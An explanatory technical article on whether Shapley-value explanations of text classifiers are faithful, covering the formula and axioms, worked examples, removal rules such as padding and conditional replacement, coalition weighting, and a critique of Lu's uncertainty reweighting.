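# Testing whether Shapley explanations of text classifiers are faithful

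## Shapley values, text classifiers and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A Shapley explanation of one of its decisions gives each word a number, and the numbers together account for the classifier's output. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in 1951 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Machine-learning researchers later replaced the players with input features, such as the words of a text. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. That paper had over 29,000 citations by the time van Batenburg (2025) checked its proofs in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

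People use these explanations to find out what a model relied on, and researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects this accurately. An explanation can be unfaithful even when its Shapley values are computed without error. Following the numbers from the classifier's output onwards helps show how this happens.

### From language model to classifier

The classifiers start out as pretrained language models, which are neural networks that have learned general patterns of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. They operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, sorts the models into encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders. Encoders use the context on both sides of every token, while decoders use only what comes before it and generate text one token at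 a time. Encoder-decoders combine the two.

An encoder needs one small addition and some further training to become a classifier. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established the standard way to do this in *BERT*. They first trained their encoder to fill in hidden tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, and for classification they took the list of numbers that the last layer produces at that position (768 numbers in the smaller version of the model). A new weight matrix turns this list into one raw score per class, called the logit. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained all the parameters, old and new, on labelled examples. For a two-class task, the new matrix in the smaller version holds 1,536 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in the whole model.

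*Koa-decision* (2026), a paper on making decisions with generative models, still describes fine-tuned encoders as the standard for text classification. Recent Shapley work uses them too. For example, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) fine-tunes BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and computes SHAP values from 100 model evaluations per text.

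A decoder can classify without any new layer. The user writes a prompt containing the text and a list of possible labels, then reads the model's probability for each label as the next token. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested this approach on 22 datasets without task-specific training. On the sentiment datasets, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while a model with 270 million parameters averaged 0.42. This approach also allows fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) assigns each class a capital letter and trains the decoder to produce the right letter after the text.

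Either route yields one logit per class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. A third scale is log-odds. If *p* is the probability of a class, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which with two classes equals that class's logit minus the other's. A probability of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.90 to 2.20, 0.95 to 2.94 and 0.99 to 4.60. The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the probability range, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75 to the log-odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.20.

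### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Shapley's method treats the classifier's decision as a game in which the words are the players. A coalition is a subset of the words that stays in the text while the others count as absent. The value function *v* assigns each coalition a number, usually the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that take both images and text, writes this as *v*(*S*) = *g*(*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>)). Here *S* is the coalition, *x*<sub>*S*</sub> is the input with everything outside *S* removed, *f* is the model, and *g* is a link function that sets the scale, for instance probability or log-odds. The method also needs a rule for whether to delete absent words or replace them with something else. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*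 (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a padding token.

For a text with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when word *i* is added to the coalition *S*. If the words are added to an empty text one at a time, each in its usual place in the sentence, the fraction in front of the bracket is the share of all *n*! possible orders in which exactly the words of *S* are added before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore a word's average effect on the output over all these orders.

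Four axioms hold for this formula and for no other:

- Efficiency: the values of all the words add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect on every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game's value function is the sum of two others, each word's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

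In the classical theory, an empty coalition has a value of zero. A classifier, however, outputs a probability even for an empty text, so efficiency here concerns the difference between its outputs for the full text and the empty one. Sources also list the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three, because Shapley's original version of efficiency already implies the dummy property. Lundberg and Lee relied on consistency, which requires that a word's value not fall if the model changes so that the word's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. They held that consistency made symmetry redundant. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and proves that the values are unique once symmetry is restored as an axiom.

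### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the review "slow confusing film" negative. It gives the negative class a probability of 0.50 with no words, 0.70 with "slow" alone, 0.90 with "confusing" alone and 0.95 with both, and "film" never changes the probability. The three words can be added in six orders. For each order, the table shows how much each word changes the probability when it is added.

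| Order of entry | slow | confusing | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, confusing, film | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| slow, film, confusing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| film, slow, confusing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| confusing, slow, film | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| confusing, film, slow | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| film, confusing, slow | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For "slow", the coalitions are the empty one, "confusing" alone, "film" alone, and both words together, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The effects of adding "slow" are 0.20, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, and their weighted sum is 0.125. The three Shapley values add up to 0.45, which is 0.95 − 0.50, as efficiency requires.

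Leave-one-out is a simpler method that removes each word alone from the full text and records how far the output falls. Removing "slow" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, removing "confusing" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.70, and removing "film" leaves it unchanged, so the scores are 0.05, 0.25 and 0. They sum to 0.30, which leaves 0.15 of the rise from 0.50 to 0.95 not assigned to any word.

The missing amount is the overlap between the two words. Individually, "slow" adds 0.20 and "confusing" adds 0.40, but together they add only 0.45 rather than 0.60. The Shapley value subtracts half of this 0.15 overlap from each word's individual effect, whereas leave-one-out subtracts all of it from both. Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the total effect. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show this in *llmSHAP* with a game in which two features have no effect individually but together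 raise the output from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out gives each feature 1, which adds up to twice the total effect, while the Shapley value gives each one half.

Efficiency also requires that the same coalition always has the same value. Naudot and colleagues point out that this fails when the value comes from text that a language model generates with some randomness. In the sum of the Shapley values, an intermediate coalition's value appears with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another, and two separate draws may not cancel. Storing the first result and reusing it fixes this, as does reading the label probabilities directly, as long as the model returns the same probabilities for the same input.

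### Faithfulness and plausibility

This arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.125 and 0.325 describe the classifier well. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation that gives most of the credit to "confusing" is plausible because a human reader would also take that word as a complaint. If the classifier had instead learned to label every very short review negative, the same explanation would be just as plausible but unfaithful.

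Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge believes it and there are legal consequences.

Asking people therefore does not test faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the model more often when it was right, and so do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Human-provided correct labels are also unsuitable, because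 a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what led to that prediction.

Shapley research has not always distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP partly with user studies in which its values matched human intuition better than those of other methods, and Jacovi and Goldberg name their paper among those that conflate the two qualities. Another case is the comparison of TransSHAP, a version of SHAP for BERT, with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. Palikhe and colleagues report that users slightly preferred LIME overall. That preference can help in designing a display, but it doesn't show whether either method reflects how BERT makes its predictions.

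Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. They called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. One explanation can then be called more faithful than another, provided there is some way to measure the difference.

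### What the axioms leave open

The axioms involve no human judgement about individual explanations, but their guarantee is limited because exact Shapley values satisfy them for the game that someone has chosen. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem includes this condition, since it holds for a given mapping from coalitions to model inputs. A different value function produces different Shapley values, which satisfy the axioms equally well.

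In the film review, changing the scale of the value function changes how much "slow" and "confusing" appear to overlap. With log-odds as the value function, "slow" gets 0.797, "confusing" 2.147 and "film" 0, which sum to 2.944. "Slow" adds 0.85 if it enters before "confusing" and 0.75 if it enters after, so the two words hardly overlap. On the probability scale, the effect of "slow" falls from 0.20 if it enters before "confusing" to 0.05 if it enters after. Both sets of Shapley values are exact, and no axiom determines whether the classifier treats the two words as largely redundant.

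A Shapley value also averages a word's effects across coalitions. "Slow" has a Shapley value of 0.125, but its effect in any given coalition is either 0.20 or 0.05. Jacovi and Goldberg note that using word-by-word scores as explanations assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Where that assumption fails, one number per word cannot fully describe the words' effects, however carefully it is computed.

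Another limit is that Shapley values depend on the model only through its outputs on the coalitions, as van Batenburg observes. "Slow confusing film" has eight coalitions, so eight probabilities determine the whole explanation. A lookup table holding those probabilities would get exactly the same Shapley values as a fine-tuned BERT that produced them. This is a serious gap if faithfulness means describing the computation inside the network, but it matters much less if faithfulness means describing how the output depends on the words. Even then, one can still ask whether those eight inputs were the right ones to try.

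Some critics argue that even exact Shapley values can be misleading. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value and a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no inputs, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. In both papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that by itself guarantees the prediction.

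A two-input rule shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. The output is 1 if either input is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first input is "yes" and the second is "no". The first input alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant in the strict sense. If the value of a coalition is the average output over all settings of the absent inputs, it is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only the first known, 0.50 with only the second known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are then 0.375 for the first input and −0.125 for the second, so the irrelevant input gets a negative score.

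A defender of Shapley values can reply that −0.125 is not a mistake, because learning that the second input is "no" lowers the expected output as long as the first is unknown. The disagreement is then about what "important" should mean. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar argument, that the game-theoretic formulation does not match the purposes for which people propose to use the values. This seems the better diagnosis. Shapley values may still be faithful in some uses, but showing this requires an argument that does not rest on the axioms.

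The problem becomes practical when there are two sets of values to choose between. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a fine-tuned BERT that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. One version of the game replaced absent words with random words from the dataset, and the other replaced them with words that fitted the remaining text. Both versions ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but Lu judged that both often misplaced "plot" and "but". The ranking Lu treated as correct came from collecting possible rankings from language-processing researchers and running quantitative tests on them, as there was no independent record of what BERT had relied on. This leaves open how to tell which of two Shapley explanations of one prediction is more faithful when each is exact for its own game.

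## Choosing a Shapley design for text

Four choices determine the Shapley values for a given classifier and text: what counts as a player, which scale the output is read on, what replaces an absent word (the removal rule), and how much weight each coalition gets. A Shapley design is one full set of these choices. Lu's two explanations of "plot is fun but confusing" differed only in the removal rule. Researchers have argued about that choice most, but the other three also change the values.

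### Units

The classifier receives tokens, so the simplest design makes every token a player. But tokenisers split rare words into pieces, and a reader gains little from separate scores for the fragments of "condescending". Using whole words as players makes the explanation easier to read. It also reduces the number of coalitions, which doubles with each extra player.

Adding up the scores of a word's pieces does not always give the score the word would get as a single player. Suppose three tokens raise the output from 0 to 1, but only when all three are present. By symmetry, each gets 1/3. If the first two are pieces of one word, their scores add up to 2/3. If the design instead treats that word as a single player, the word and the third token each get 1/2. The discrepancy comes from effects that need both pieces and at least one other token.

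There is also a case for scoring units longer than a word. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review of 41 methods, calls scoring only individual words an oversimplification, because words interact strongly and their contribution depends on context. One method it describes, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the parts interact least, scoring each piece at every level. For example, it might first separate "Sorry!" from "I wish that went better" and then divide the longer part.

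In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) chose the phrases by hand to explain why FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, gave a score of 0.94 to a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Their comparison sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. The phrase "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores. They kept "the company reported" in every coalition, so it could receive no credit, whether or not it affected the score. Choosing phrases by hand makes the explanation very readable, but a long phrase hides which of its words the model responds to.

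The same decision arises when a decoder classifies by prompt. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* treats the image and the question as players and keeps the answer instructions and the template in place throughout. A similar design for reviews would leave the prompt in the "empty" text, so the Shapley values would explain only what the review adds to the prompt.

### Output scale

On the probability scale, a Shapley value of 0.125 means that a word raises the probability of the class by 12.5 percentage points on average. Anyone who acts on the probability can use this number directly. Whatever a word adds to the probability of one class, it takes from the others. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposes this property as an axiom called class zero-sum. Log-odds satisfy it for two classes, but not in general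 for more.

The argument for log-odds is that the classifier's last layer adds up evidence in logits. Two words whose effects add in logits can therefore look redundant in probabilities, as "slow" and "confusing" did. But log-odds give heavy weight to changes near certainty. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90, although few users would care about the first change.

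When the removal rule uses several replacements for one absent word, a design that uses log-odds also has to specify whether it averages the probabilities before converting them to log-odds or averages the individual log-odds. Suppose two replacements give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.745, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.07, but the mean of their individual log-odds is 2.30.

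Another output to explain is the probability of positive sentiment minus that of negative sentiment, which Chen and Guo use as their score. For classifiers with many classes, they suggest explaining the difference between two class probabilities to show why the model prefers one class to the other. By additivity, a word's value for this difference is its value for the first class minus its value for the second. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaced log-probabilities with probabilities because it explained freely generated answers. The model's decoding reveals only a few of the possible answers, so the log-probabilities of the rest are unavailable. A classifier with a fixed list of labels does not have this problem.

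### Deleting, padding and masking

A classifier always needs some input, so a Shapley design needs a rule for what the classifier receives when a word is absent. The table shows how the main removal rules change "plot is fun but confusing" when "fun" is absent.

| Removal rule | What the classifier receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "plot is but confusing" | Often ungrammatical, and later words move up |
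| Padding token | A filler token in place of "fun" | The filler may still influence the other words |
| Mask or unknown-word token | A placeholder in place of "fun" | Fine-tuning texts rarely contain the placeholder |
| Attention masking | All five words, with "fun" hidden from the others | Can leave a gap in the position numbers |
| Fixed neutral text | A word that someone chose in advance | The values depend on that choice |
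| Random replacement | A word from another text in the dataset | May not fit the kept words |
| Conditional replacement | A word that fits the kept words | Can credit words that the model ignores |
| Causal replacement | A word drawn from a causal model of the text | Requires a causal model |

Harbecke and Alt show how deletion can mislead, using a hypothetical sentiment classifier that treats any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a sentence it correctly labels positive, such as "It's a masterpiece", would sharply lower the positive score, while deleting words from a negative sentence would change nothing. The attribution scores would therefore measure the classifier's reaction to broken grammar rather than show which words carry sentiment.

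Placeholder tokens preserve the length of the text but have a similar problem. Mask tokens replaced hidden words in BERT's pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning texts do not contain them, so the labelled data do not determine how the classifier should respond to them.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to measure whether a stand-in represents absence. They broke down a network's outputs on all masked versions of an input into patterns, each of which contributes only when all its variables are present. A good stand-in disables every pattern that involves the masked variable and creates no new ones. In one of their examples, the output is (*p* − 2)(*q* − 3), with *p* = 3 and *q* = 4. If absence is represented by *p* = 2 and *q* = 3, there is a single pattern and each variable gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If 1 represents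 absence for both variables, the Shapley values become −1 for *p* and 0 for *q*.

They then measured the leftover and newly created effects in image classifiers as a ratio, where lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for black pixels, 0.30 for average pixels and 0.38 for conditional replacement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was 0.66, 0.80 and 0.40. As expected, stand-ins that the researchers learned for this purpose did best on both. Average pixels beat conditional replacement on MNIST but were the worst option on CIFAR-10. How natural a stand-in looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a network, and a rule that works for one classifier may fail for another.

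### Padding and deletion in RoBERTa

Padding and deletion can be the same removal rule in RoBERTa, a widely used, retrained version of BERT with nearly the same architecture. When Lu scored explanations of RoBERTa, padding out the top words and deleting them gave identical results. Lu suggested that RoBERTa's training might have made it more robust to variations in its input, but the source code offers a simpler explanation.

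A transformer needs a position number for every token, because otherwise it has no record of word order. In the RoBERTa code from Hugging Face, a company that maintains a popular library of language models, a function keeps a running count of the tokens that are not padding. Each real token gets its count plus a constant, and every padding token gets the same reserved number. vLLM, a separate program for running language models, numbers RoBERTa's positions in this way too. The BERT code numbers all positions consecutively, with padding included. Leaving out the constant and the special markers at the start and end, the positions are:

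| Input | plot | is | (fun) | but | confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "fun" padded out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| RoBERTa, "fun" padded out | 1 | 2 | none | 3 | 4 |
| Either model, "fun" deleted | 1 | 2 | none | 3 | 4 |

Even with equal positions, the other tokens might still draw information from the padding. An attention mask prevents this by reducing the weight of the hidden tokens to effectively zero, but if the user supplies no mask, the code makes every token visible, including the padding. When the mask hides the padding, the remaining tokens have the same identities and positions as in the shortened text and can attend to the same tokens. The classification layer reads only the opening marker, so the outputs for the padded and shortened texts must be equal, apart from rounding.

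This would explain Lu's result if the padding was hidden, which Lu does not specify. In BERT, hidden padding leaves a gap in the position numbers that deletion closes, and Lu found similar but not identical results there. The equivalence in RoBERTa also requires deleting tokens from the token list, because deleting letters from the raw text and tokenising it again can change the neighbouring tokens. The equivalence also fails if the user feeds in embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) without position numbers, because the code then counts every position. When the equivalence holds, testing an explanation with both padding and deletion repeats the same test.

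### Random or conditional replacement

Replacing absent words with real ones avoids placeholders, but requires choosing a source for the replacements. With random replacement, the value of a coalition is the classifier's average output when the words outside the coalition are replaced with words from other texts. With conditional replacement, the average is over texts that are likely given the kept words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley explanations.

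*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example that isolates the disagreement. A model has two inputs and outputs the first, *x*<sub>1</sub>. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. In the case considered here, both are 1.

| Kept inputs | Value with random replacement | Value with conditional replacement |
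|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Random replacement draws *x*<sub>1</sub> independently of *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional replacement sets *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1 because *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, so the average output rises to 1. Under random replacement, *x*<sub>1</sub> adds 0.5 whether it enters first or second and *x*<sub>2</sub> never adds anything, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under conditional replacement, whichever input enters first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.25, 0.25).

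In the conditional explanation, *x*<sub>2</sub> gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. This does not break the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit only for players that never change the value of a coalition. In the conditional game, an input can change that value without affecting the model's output, as *x*<sub>2</sub> does.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a reason to reject conditional replacement. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into a program. Changing one feature of the object may change others, but in the program one can set *x*<sub>2</sub> to any value without changing *x*<sub>1</sub>, and random replacement measures exactly that effect. They also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement and used random replacement as an approximation, assuming that features were independent. Janzing and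 colleagues argue that random replacement was correct from the start and that attempts to "improve" the approximation made it worse.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the opposite view. They argue that random replacement combines features into inputs that never occur in the data, where a neural network's output may be arbitrary because training never constrained it. In one experiment they generated data with 20 features, where an outlier was a case whose first five features disagreed with the rest. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore rank those five highest. Random replacement failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level, because it had created outliers in coalitions that should have looked normal. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

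They also showed that random replacement can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features carried much the same information. With random replacement, the Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

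Conditional replacement gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data. This is an advantage because nobody can conceal a dependence by rewriting the model, but it also means the method cannot show which of two perfectly correlated inputs a model uses. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional Shapley values come to describe how informative each feature is about the label, so they explain the data as much as the model.

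Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the right replacement rule depends on the purpose. Their example of being "true to the model" is a bank's system for granting loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages one by one. Ranking by random-replacement values led to a much larger fall in the predicted risk. But this test favours random replacement almost by construction, because in a linear model a feature's random-replacement value equals its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test produces.

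Chen and colleagues' example of being "true to the data" comes from cancer research. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional replacement spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than random replacement did. They also found that random replacement gave better results when the model itself spread weight across correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule.

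If faithfulness means reflecting what the classifier relied on, random replacement is the better choice, because it gives no credit to a word that never affects the output. Its weakness is the quality of the spliced texts. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tries to fix this while keeping the advantage of random replacement, by intervening on features only where the result still resembles real data. In synthetic tests with models that were indistinguishable on the data, its values were robust to changes in how the models behaved outside the data, and were closer overall to the true random-replacement values.

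The word "interventional" is confusing because it has two meanings. Janzing and colleagues use it to mean random replacement, because they intervene on the program's inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the intervention is on features in the world, so setting one feature also changes whatever it causes, and the method can separate direct from indirect effects. Lu leaves this method out because it requires knowing the causal structure. It is hard to say what a causal diagram of the words in a film review would contain.

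Random replacement can avoid word salad by filling all the absent positions from one donor text. Lu gives the example of keeping "most new movies have" and taking the last three words from "a technical triumph and an extraordinary bore". The result, "most new movies have an extraordinary bore", is odd but close to a real review. Conditional replacement needs a language model, whose word probabilities may not match the dataset. The mismatch should matter most in small coalitions, where few kept words constrain the replacements. Harbecke and Alt also warn that the language model's errors could grow as more words are absent.

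Harbecke and Alt explained RoBERTa's predictions by using BERT to replace single words. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with scores from deletion on SST-2, and only 0.25 on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their scores are not Shapley values, because they change one word of the full text at a time, but they show how much the removal rule can matter. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only their method gave "forced" a high score. The 100 replacements for "forced" included words like "warm" and "beautiful", which turned the prediction positive, so part of its score reflects the sentiment of the replacement words.

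### Weighting and restricting coalitions

The standard formula weights every order of the words equally. Some designs change this to save computation, to respect the structure of language or to emphasise particular effects. The three tokens that raise the output from 0 to 1 only when all three are present illustrate what each change does. They are labelled A, B and C here, in the order they appear in the text.

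Jianbo Chen and three co-authors introduced L-Shapley and C-Shapley in 2018. Both methods assume that a word interacts mainly with its neighbours. L-Shapley computes each word's Shapley value using only the words in a window around it, while C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words. If an effect requires three consecutive words, A, B and C, and the window extends one token to each side, L-Shapley includes all three only when it scores B. B therefore gets 1/3 of the effect, A and C get 0, and the remaining two thirds is missing from the scores. This may be acceptable in a long text where distant words rarely interact, but it is a poor fit for a review whose last sentence reverses the rest.

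The Owen value puts players into groups, such as phrases or sentences, and allows only orders in which the members of a group enter together. If A and B form a group, C enters either before both or after both. The values are then 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, which still add up to 1. A and B together get 1/2, the same as they would as a single player, so the discrepancy between word pieces and whole words disappears. However, the Owen value does not preserve symmetry between groups, because A and C contribute equally to the game but receive different values. Enouen and colleagues build on this idea for long inputs by scoring whole documents first, then the sentences in the important documents, and finally the words in the important sentences.

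They also use the Banzhaf value, which includes each of the other words independently with a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, every coalition has the same weight. Each of the three tokens then gets 1/4, because the other two are both present a quarter of the time. The three values sum to 3/4.

WeightedSHAP, by Kwon and Zou (2022), lets the user define what makes a ranking good and searches for the weights that best meet that definition. In the film review, "slow" adds 0.20 to the empty text and 0.05 to the text that lacks only "slow", so its score could be anywhere between these figures, depending on the weights. With all the weight on the largest coalition, the method becomes leave-one-out. Adapting the weights to a purpose is sensible, but if the purpose is a high faithfulness score, that score is no longer an independent test.

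Another extension adds players to measure the effect of word order, which ordinary Shapley values for text do not capture because every kept word stays in its place. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Kaiji Lu and Datta, 2022; a different Lu wrote *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*) gives each word two players, one for its presence and one for its position. When a position player is absent, the method shuffles that word among the free places. One version keeps the remaining words at their exact positions, while another preserves only their relative order. The usual axioms still hold, but doubling the players gives a five-word text 1,024 coalitions instead of 32.

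Lu and Datta tested the idea on sequences of symbols where they knew the right answer. One network detected a repeated symbol at the start of a sequence, another detected adjacent repeats anywhere, and a third detected any repeat. For sequences that began with a repeat, ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three networks, while the order-sensitive values told them apart. For a BERT model that wrongly inferred "The lawyers visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyers", the order-sensitive values were large and positive for the presence of the words, and small and negative for their order.

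### Lu's uncertainty reweighting

Lu's own method also changes a weight, though not a coalition's, to address replacements that carry sentiment themselves. In "plot is fun but confusing", suppose the coalition is "is fun but" and conditional replacement changes "confusing" to "brief". BERT gives the negative class a probability of 0.5147 when "practice" replaces "plot" and 0.0347 when "plot" is kept, so adding "plot" appears to lower the probability by 0.48. If the replacements are instead "vague" for "confusing" and "script" for "plot", adding "plot" lowers the probability from 0.8203 to 0.7113.

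In the ranking that Lu treats as correct, "plot" is the second-strongest contributor to the negative label. Lu's diagnosis is that "practice" and "script" push the classifier towards negative, so the comparison measures "plot" against them instead of against its absence. An ideal replacement would reveal nothing about the label. Lu therefore gives more weight to replacements that leave the label uncertain. For random replacement, the algorithm scores word *i* as follows:

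1. Draw a random order of the words and a random donor text.
2. Build text *A*, which keeps word *i* and the words before it in that order and takes the rest from the donor.
3. Build text *B*, which is the same except that the donor's word also replaces word *i*.
4. Find the label probabilities that go with the replacement for word *i*, and compute their entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*. Divide it by log<sub>2</sub> of the number of labels to get the normalised entropy *Ĥ*.
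5. Record *f*(*A*) − *Ĥ* × *f*(*B*), where *f* is the probability of the predicted class.
6. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

With two labels, *Ĥ* is 1 when a replacement leaves them equally likely and 0.47 when it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Lu does not say how to obtain these probabilities, but one way would be to run the classifier on the replacement word alone.

If *Ĥ* is always 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Otherwise, the recorded quantity splits into two parts:

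$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(A)-\hat H f(B)\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(A)-f(B)\bigr]}_{\text{Shapley value}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\hat H)\,f(B)\bigr]}_{\text{added term}}.$$

The added term is never negative, and it does not depend on word *i* because text *B* does not contain that word. The method therefore gives each word a bonus based on its replacements and the rest of the text.

We can see the effect in "slow confusing film" if we treat the earlier probabilities as averages over replacements and assume *Ĥ* is always 0.6.

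| Word | Shapley value | Added term | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.125 | 0.280 | 0.405 |
| confusing | 0.325 | 0.240 | 0.565 |
| film | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Total | 0.450 | 0.820 | 1.270 |

"Film" never changes the output, yet it gets a score of 0.30 and the largest bonus of the three words, because removing it leaves the strongest words in the text. This violates the dummy axiom. The scores also violate the efficiency axiom, because they add up to 1.27 while the probability rises by only 0.45. The reweighted scores are therefore not Shapley values.

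Reweighting doesn't change the ranking in this example. More generally, if the words' effects are additive and *Ĥ* is constant, reweighting shrinks the gaps between scores by a factor of (1 + *Ĥ*)/2 but keeps their order. Any change in the ranking must come from interactions between words or differences in entropy between replacements. Lu reports that reweighting improved the faithfulness scores of both random and conditional replacement in BERT. The method may therefore produce useful rankings, but the axioms don't justify the size of its scores.

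One could keep the underlying idea within Shapley's framework by giving more weight to donor texts whose words reveal less about the label. Dividing the weights by their total and using the same ones for every word and every coalition would give each coalition a single value. The results would then be true Shapley values for a game with more neutral replacements.

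## Estimating the values with a limited number of model calls

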